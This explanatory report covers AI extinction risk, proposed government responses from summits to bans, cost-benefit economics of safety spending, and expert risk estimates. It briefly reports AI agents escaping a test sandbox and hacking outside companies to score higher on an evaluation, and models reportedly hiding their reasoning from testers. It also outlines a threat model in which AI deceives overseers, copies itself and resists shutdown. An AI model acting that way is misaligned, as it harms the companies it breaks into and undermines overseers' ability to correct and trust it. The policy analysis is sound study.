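# AI Extinction Risk and Political Urgency: How Public Alarm Becomes Government Action

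## What are governments being asked to do about the risk of extinction from AI?

Some scientists, legislators and people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe that advanced AI systems could one day kill every human being. Since 2023 they have been asking governments for responses ranging from a public acknowledgement of the danger to a legal ban on the most powerful systems. Other prominent figures in the field think the danger is remote or imaginary and new laws are unnecessary.

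On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, called AI a "national emergency" on the floor of the US Senate. He said that if AI became smarter than humans, it might escape their control and threaten the existence of the species. He argued that a health department would shut a restaurant that made its customers sick, yet Congress lets companies build a product that leading experts think could wipe out humanity (Common Dreams, 2026). He wants Congress to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced systems, and he promised to reintroduce a bill to do so in January. He claimed no expertise of his own but said, "I do listen to the experts" (Hindustan Times, *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*).

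Two days earlier Anthropic, a leading AI company, had announced its own slowdown. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and put off the early training of its next one by six weeks. Common Dreams overstated this as a halt to development.

Sanders also answered critics who call him an alarmist, saying they are asking the public to trust the billionaires who own the AI companies. He conceded that they might be right and that AI might turn out well without safeguards, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." His argument holds even if the danger is fairly unlikely, but it assumes that a ban would make people safer and that its downsides would be much smaller than the harm it guards against. His opponents accept neither assumption.

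### The terms and the argument

Extinction risk is the chance that an event kills every human being. Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a lasting loss of control to AI systems. People in the debate often shift between the two. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), wrote in September 2026 that "AI could kill all humans", which is a claim about extinction. That same week Paul Christiano, a researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence, and that "most people could die". He was describing an existential catastrophe that some people might survive. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quoted the two men side by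 side.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human abilities in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that current models cannot yet do this without people but may soon be able to, as UNN reported in *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

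The basic argument for extinction risk is that developers train AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure what goals a system ends up with. A capable system with goals that nobody intended would have reason to deceive its overseers, copy itself elsewhere and resist being shut down, since a shutdown would stop it from reaching those goals. If such systems also improved their successors faster than people could follow, people might not notice a mistake until it was too late to correct. A person or group could also use an obedient system to design a disease that kills most of the world's population, an example given by Veiga in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Competition makes both dangers harder to prevent. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground. Axios' *AI labs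 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each act in their own interest both end up worse off.

### Who has raised the alarm

This worry is much older than today's AI industry. The mathematician Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 lecture that machines would at some stage take control. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (TimesLIVE, *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears*, 2026).

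The warnings turned into requests to governments in 2023. In March, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for at least six months and, failing that, asking governments to "step in and institute a moratorium", as quoted by Bernie Sanders's Senate office. In May, a one-sentence statement called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The statement named no specific measures, which probably helps explain why so many people with different politics and commercial interests signed it.

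In a June 2024 letter, current and former employees of AI companies made a narrower request for protection for employees who speak up. TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’* notes that the letter named human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI, and that every current OpenAI employee who signed did so anonymously.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the pause letter, published a call to prohibit superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon among its backers. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin's *Prominent Scientists,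 Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell has a point about the intent, but in practice a developer who could not meet the conditions would have to stop, and at present nobody claims to meet them.

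In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their own models over the next two months. These episodes are relevant to one early step in the extinction argument, in which an AI system pursues a goal by means that nobody authorised. They happened during security tests in which developers had set the models to practise hacking, and they provide little evidence about whether an AI system could or would kill anyone.

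A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary, but they did not ask for a pause.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views. Many of his colleagues had heard these concerns before. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes one who wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public." Within days, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. In November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI gave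 a more specific warning, telling reporters that some unreleased models had hidden their reasoning from the people testing them. International Business Times UK relayed this account in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*, but it rests on unnamed sources and outsiders cannot check it.

### Who disputes it

The critics deny different things. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told CBS in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 and called the warnings "irresponsible". His denial covered only the years up to 2030, and in the same interview he accepted that concerns about AI safety are legitimate. He treats safety as an engineering problem and wants governments to apply existing laws before writing new ones. As Hong pointed out in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026), Nvidia supplies the chips on which much of the industry's expansion depends,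 so a slowdown would cost it a lot of money.

Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain, goes further and calls the extinction scenarios "much more science fiction than science". He wants companies to work on practical problems such as testing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. President Trump has called the concerns a "hoax". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objects more to the remedy than to the fear, because he thinks competition and legal liability already give each company enough reason to be careful.

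The most precise objection comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies. He thinks that AI is already doing harm and that people inside the companies sincerely hold the fears they express. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that he had never seen a convincing account of how a hostile, superintelligent machine would get from wanting power to killing everyone. Most versions of the argument do have this gap. It weakens the case for extinction much more than the case for disasters that would leave survivors.

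### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: how large the risk is, whether government must act now, and what it should do. Political urgency is the judgement that government must act before dealing with other business or before better evidence is available. It answers the second question. It does not follow from the size of the risk alone, and it does not determine which action government should take.

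In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought AI might in extreme cases threaten humanity itself. He nevertheless opposed detailed binding law at that time because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. An early statute might have burdened companies with paperwork and missed the real hazard. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, hoping the evidence would guide better laws later. By June 2026 Amodei judged that the risks had arrived, and he asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block a model's release.

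Waiting for evidence is also risky, as Amodei acknowledges. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In November 2026, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year.

Sanders and Amodei, who spoke within two days of each other, both consider the danger grave and the need for law pressing, but they disagree about what governments should do. Sanders wants a pause on advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. The company he runs had listed its shares eleven days earlier, so readers may discount his view of pauses, though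 his reasons can still be judged on their merits.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at zero can still want urgent laws. Anthropic's proposal would have outsiders test for four dangers, and two of them, cyberattacks and biological weapons, can worry people who don't believe AI could cause extinction.

### A ladder of government action

The measures under discussion form a rough ladder, from those that bind nobody to those that forbid a technology outright.

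| Rung | What happens | Example or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A government declares the risk a priority | The request in the one-sentence statement of May 2023 |
| Summit | Governments meet and issue joint declarations | Bletchley Park, England, November 2023 |
| Research body | A public institute tests models and studies their risks | Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Voluntary accord | Companies promise safeguards, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 |
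| Disclosure duty | Developers must publish safety procedures and report serious incidents | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
| Audit | Qualified outsiders must test models and inspect companies | Mandatory third-party testing, as Anthropic proposes |
| Licence | A developer needs official approval, which the state can refuse or withdraw | The US system for certifying aircraft |
| Ban | The law forbids a class of systems, for a time or until developers meet set conditions | The call of October 2025; Sanders's bill |

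The four lower rungs depend on persuasion. Disclosure duties and the measures above them are binding rules, meaning laws or regulations backed by penalties. The rungs are ordered by how much they restrict developers, so a higher rung does not necessarily protect people better. For example, an audit by competent inspectors could achieve more than a ban that no one can verify.

Huang and Zuckerberg would instead rely on ordinary liability law, which makes those who cause damage pay for it. Fear of a lawsuit can make a company careful about harms it could be made to pay for. But that fear is a weak restraint when the damage would exceed the company's worth, and no one could bring a lawsuit after an extinction.

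Those who want more than this ask for different rungs. OpenAI has called for common testing, independent assessment and clear rules on reporting incidents, according to Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, which amounts to disclosure and audit. Amodei, who takes aviation as his model, would let government block or reverse a release. This comes close to licensing, though he would limit the power to four named dangers and guard it against political favouritism. He adds that AI may come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments would then need stronger measures. "Pacing the Frontier" calls for the means to enforce a slowdown to be ready before anyone decides to use them. Sanders and the Future of Life Institute ask for the top rung.

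Amodei's essay of November 2026 proposes a measure between a licence and a ban, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait a fixed period before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. UNN reported that he recommends 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic, under pressure from investors and competitors, has so far committed itself to 14. A law could require the same wait of every company in its jurisdiction, so that none of them would fall behind the others by observing it.

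## Does a small chance of extinction justify large public spending?

Every measure on this ladder has drawbacks. A public research institute needs funding, and a ban might delay economic growth and new medicines. Governments weigh similar trade-offs when they write rules for roads or air pollution, and they have a standard method for valuing a small reduction in the risk of death. Researchers who apply this method to catastrophes conclude that governments spend far too little on preventing them. They make a good case for modest spending on research and safeguards. The case is weaker for very large budgets, and it does not cover a pause or a ban.

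### What a life is worth to a regulator

The method relies on the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small risk reductions that together save one life on average. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $7 million. This does not put a price on any particular person, and nobody in the group would accept $7 million to die.

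Researchers can estimate how much people value a lower risk of death by asking what they would pay for it, or by observing how much they spend on products such as smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wage data. The Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million per death prevented, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

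### A worked example

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply these figures to a ten-year package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so their calculation includes disasters well short of extinction. They claim the package would lower the chance of such an event during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and value that reduction as follows.

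| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe | 5 billion deaths among fewer than 9 billion people | At least 5/9 |
| Reduction in each American's risk of death | 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 | About 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average | 0.055% × 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value if the benefit came at once | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
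| Value if the benefit comes in ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Cost of the package | Projected spending over ten years | Less than $400 billion |

The fifth step is discounting. Agencies count a later benefit for less than an immediate one because people prefer to have good things sooner and the money could earn a return in the meantime. A rate of 7% a year cuts the value roughly in half over a decade. Shulman and Thornley chose the lowest value of life in the official range and the highest official discount rate. They also assumed the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end, and they counted no benefits to foreigners or from preventing smaller disasters.

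The package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.062 percentage points, or one chance in 1,600 ($400 billion ÷ $646 billion × 0.1). With the Transportation Department's main value of life and a 3% discount rate, one chance in 4,000 would be enough (our calculation). The two men think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

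The argument depends almost entirely on that first number, which the paper defends with a thought experiment. It considers a huge set of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claims that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. The paper calls this a low bar, which it is if the danger is as large as the paper estimates. It puts the total risk from the three sources at about 1.85% for the decade. By simple arithmetic, the package would need to remove only about a thirtieth of that risk to break even, or a third if the true risk were a tenth as large. The risk figures are expert judgements, and no one has measured how much such programmes reduce the risk.

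The calculation also has much less to do with AI than its use in the AI debate suggests. The itemised costs total $319.6 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety research and governance. Most of the rest would go to defence against pandemics, including a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Unlike AI disasters, pandemics have a record to draw on. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year.

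Still, the AI part alone would need to achieve little to justify its funding. On the same assumptions, it would repay $10 billion by lowering the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000 (own calculation). Unless the risk is close to zero, it is hard to be confident that a decade of serious research on controlling AI systems would achieve less than that. But this supports only the first $10 billion, and the next $100 billion might not do as well.

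The spending is harder to justify by a stricter standard that American health analysts often use, which is whether a treatment costs less than $50,000 for each year of healthy life it adds. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley value the reduction in risk at $412 billion, barely above the cost of the whole package. Halving the threshold to $50,000 would halve that value to about $206 billion, and the package would fail, although they believe many of its parts would still pass. They reply that the $50,000 threshold dates from the 1990s and has no principled basis.

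### Why leave out future generations?

This sum leaves out the best-known argument for preventing extinction. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, point out that extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. If trillions of people could have lived good lives, their absence would be a far greater moral loss than the deaths of everyone alive today.

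Shulman and Thornley have some sympathy with this view, but they think democratic governments cannot base policy on it, partly because many citizens reject the premise. The argument also "overshoots". If a trillion future lives are at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 1,000 of them on average, and almost any sacrifice by people alive now can look worthwhile. The argument could justify paying scientists large salaries to stay away from any technology that adds even a tiny risk, or building underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation and never leave. Governments would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for this, and they would lose the support of most of their citizens.

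Ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not have this problem, because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay. It is also familiar, because US presidents since Reagan have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations.

They add that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They argue that the best measures are cheap enough to pass a cost-benefit test, and that further measures achieve less once those are in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, and a 10% chance that a spreading disease ends in existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1%. Halving either probability lowers that risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only a quarter of a point. This argument is plausible for pandemics but less certain for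 AI, where the most important measure might turn out to be very expensive.

Longtermists can still try to persuade their fellow citizens. If each American were willing to give $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things like refuges for survivors.

Not everyone accepts the compromise. At a 7% discount rate, a life saved a century from now counts for about 1/870 of a life saved today, so the standard method gives distant generations almost no weight. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), a journal article by economists in Taiwan, uses a discount rate of zero in its main model, so people of all generations count equally. That is a respectable ethical position, but using it to set public budgets brings the overshoot back.

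### A model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) also leaves future generations out of his main calculation, but he looks only at AI. He uses "existential risk" to mean only the risk of extinction.

Jones first compares AI risk with Covid-19. The United States in effect spent about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), in lost economic activity, to respond to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile. But Jones treats the comparison as limited, since the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount.

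His second estimate starts from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is 20 years away, that sum spread over the period comes to about 5% of GDP a year. The justified amount is smaller if spending does little to reduce the danger.

To allow for this, Jones builds a model in which society divides its income between consumption and safety. Spending can remove only part of the risk, and each extra dollar removes less than the last. The best amount to spend is zero when, approximately,

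E × T × W < 1.

E is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. T is the number of years until the danger arrives. W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, as a multiple of one year's GDP. In his baseline case, E is 0.5, T is 10 and W is 0.6. Their product is 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If spending were five times less effective, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. It would also be zero if the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

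Since nobody knows the right inputs, he ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of equally likely values.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without any spending on safety | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0% to 99% |
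| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%. When Jones let the extinction risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%. Giving some weight to one future generation had a similar effect. The best level was zero when the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Jones chose the ranges for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the 33.1% is not the probability that safety spending is worthless.

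These budgets appear too large. In the baseline case, the model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 158% of one year's GDP in total. Yet Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 60% of one year's GDP, and this spending would remove two-thirds of that risk. An agency using his value of life would reject the programme. The cause seems to be the factor T, which makes his equation compare the effect of ten years of spending with the cost of one. Without T, the baseline product is 0.3 instead of 3, the best budget is zero, and well over a third of the simulations would also give zero. This objection comes from an arithmetic check of the March 2025 working paper, not from a published critique by another economist, and Jones may have an answer to it. His August 2025 slides give the same results. Until someone resolves the point, the 8% average is not a safe number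 to use in an argument about budgets.

A more modest conclusion still holds, that spending becomes worthwhile once the extinction risk reaches roughly 3% if the other baseline inputs are unchanged and T is left out (arithmetic). The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites found median estimates of 5% or 10%.

The baseline also makes a very pessimistic assumption about what the first dollars achieve. It implies that $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points (own calculation), whereas Shulman and Thornley expect their package to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 points, or twenty times as much. Neither work has evidence to settle the difference. In slides for a July 2025 talk, Jones listed both the effectiveness of such spending and its current level as open questions.

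By August he was calling it "straightforward" to justify spending about $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP. If each life is valued at $10 million, one year of that spending would pay for itself by reducing the chance that all Americans die by 0.003 percentage points, or one in 33,000. That reduction is larger than the spending would achieve under his own baseline assumptions, but much smaller than Shulman and Thornley expect. The spending seems a reasonable, though uncertain, bet for a field with many cheap ideas still untried.

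### How much risk is progress worth?

The question of how much to spend on safety assumes that AI will be developed. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked whether society should use a dangerous AI at all if it also brings enormous benefits. The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which economists write as γ (gamma). It describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and a calculation from his model shows that the average American has already reached six-sevenths of it.

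Jones first supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, but there would be a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start using the AI, even with γ at 1. He says he made up these yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

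In a second version, the whole risk comes at once, and AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The table gives the highest chance of extinction at which using the AI would still be worthwhile. A singularity here means consumption becomes infinite immediately.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Singularity | Singularity and half the death rate |
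|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For people who are fairly risk-averse, even unlimited wealth hardly changes how much extinction risk they would accept, because more money would add little to their well-being. Longer life changes it a great deal, because the years of life gained by curing cancer can directly offset those lost in an AI catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to deliver cures can therefore accept a much higher risk than someone who expects better gadgets, even if both agree on how dangerous AI is. Jones also notes that poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people and would be more willing to take the risk.

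Caring about the distant future does not always favour caution either. With much less discounting and γ at 2, the acceptable risk in the singularity case falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings no medical gains. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because so many future people would enjoy longer lives. A government would probably struggle to defend a 91% chance of extinction to its voters, which is another reason not to base policy directly on such models.

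Jones acknowledges two important omissions. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) objects more broadly that work like this assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to help or harm them. If he is right, the models should use a lower extinction risk, but the method could stay the same. Luke Kemp and colleagues raised a deeper objection in their 2022 climate research, which *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* reviews. They argued that multiplying probabilities by losses is not enough for assessing the worst climate outcomes. The same doubt applies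 to AI, where the probabilities are at least as uncertain.

### What about a pause?

None of these calculations shows that a pause or ban would be worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of a list of programmes, none of which would stop AI development. They also list very cautious regulation of technology as one burden of a strongly longtermist policy, because people might miss out on cures. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. An advocate of Sanders's bill who cites either work still has to show how much the pause would reduce the risk and what people would lose while it lasted.

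If advanced AI would halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, as Jones earlier assumed, each year of delay would add half a percentage point to every person's chance of dying. Counting only deaths among people now alive, a one-year pause would then have to lower the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point to be worthwhile (this report's calculation). Counting lost economic growth would raise that threshold. The threshold would be lower if medical progress would be slow even without a pause. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would also lower it, because extinction would kill the young as well as the old. A ban limited to superintelligence might lower it further if narrower systems could do much of the medical research. Jones ended his August 2025 slides by asking whether to slow down and invest in safety research, and whether to focus on narrow AI, but he did not work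 out an answer to either question.

Whether a pause would remove that much risk depends mainly on how people use the time. If five years of research would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, the delay looks well worth it even on these assumptions. If researchers can only learn by working with more advanced systems, waiting could lead to deaths and teach them little. Some economists even favour moving faster. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth might shorten the dangerous period in which humanity is advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety.

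A few people have started on the missing calculation. Tom Houlden's forum post *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), named after the paper it discusses, extended Jones's earlier model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code and said the corrected results support a pause in some cases. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (October 2026) examines how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be.

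*Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) compares pauses by all developers with pauses by the leader alone, and looks for the starting date that gives the lowest chance of global catastrophe. It assumes a competitor six months behind the leader that could catch up in twelve months. A leader who stops alone can wait about a year before the competitor overtakes it, so the value of a longer pause depends on whether others stop too.

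## Can governments act on a risk whose probability nobody can measure?

Calculating how much to spend on AI safety, or whether a pause is worthwhile, requires an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Published estimates range from almost zero to almost 100 percent, and nobody can check them. Governments can still act, because some measures make sense across a wide range of estimates. They have much less reason to adopt measures that are worthwhile only if the higher estimates are right.

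### How far apart the estimates are

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars) spent months giving estimates and trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, report these results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind but still reject its numbers.

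The research group AI Impacts polls people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 estimated the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%. The group repeated the question in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and about a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%. Only one in ten of the people invited had replied, and the sample probably underrepresents researchers from the frontier companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

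The newest panel figures are from May and June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

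| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% |
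| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |

Individuals disagree far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes its figures from secondary lists, reports that the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy put the risk at below 0.01% and 99.9% respectively. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance above 10% over the same period but called the risk from present models low (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). Neel Nanda of Google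 DeepMind gives a figure of at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*).

Estimates of the risk vary partly because people are answering different questions. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a process able to wreck the world's institutions would need another mechanism to kill the survivors. It adds that a probability means little unless the forecaster states the period it covers and the assumptions behind it.

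Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In a test connected with the 2022 tournament, 912 college graduates gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The researchers then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1-in-X" instead of a percentage. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. Being asked for a percentage makes people think of numbers between 1 and 100, while examples like lightning deaths make them think of very long odds.

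AI researchers' estimates seem steadier than that. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents in the 2023 survey, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. But steady answers may still be inaccurate, and the same researchers can be very inconsistent about timing. In the 2024 round, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation only by 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* included critics who thought the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm, while Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method.

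Estimates also depend on who answers. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard polled their audience, the median answer was about 50%, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes largely to who chose to come. Repetition can also make an estimate look better supported than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave roughly the same answer as researchers in the latest survey, but that the models were probably repeating expert polls from their training data.

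### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a forecaster should be able to justify a probability to a sceptic. They see only a few ways to do this, and think none of them works for extinction from AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened, and the substitutes people propose, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are little help in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The two men accept that the difference is one of degree, since no event exactly repeats an earlier one.

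A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Scientists can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop.

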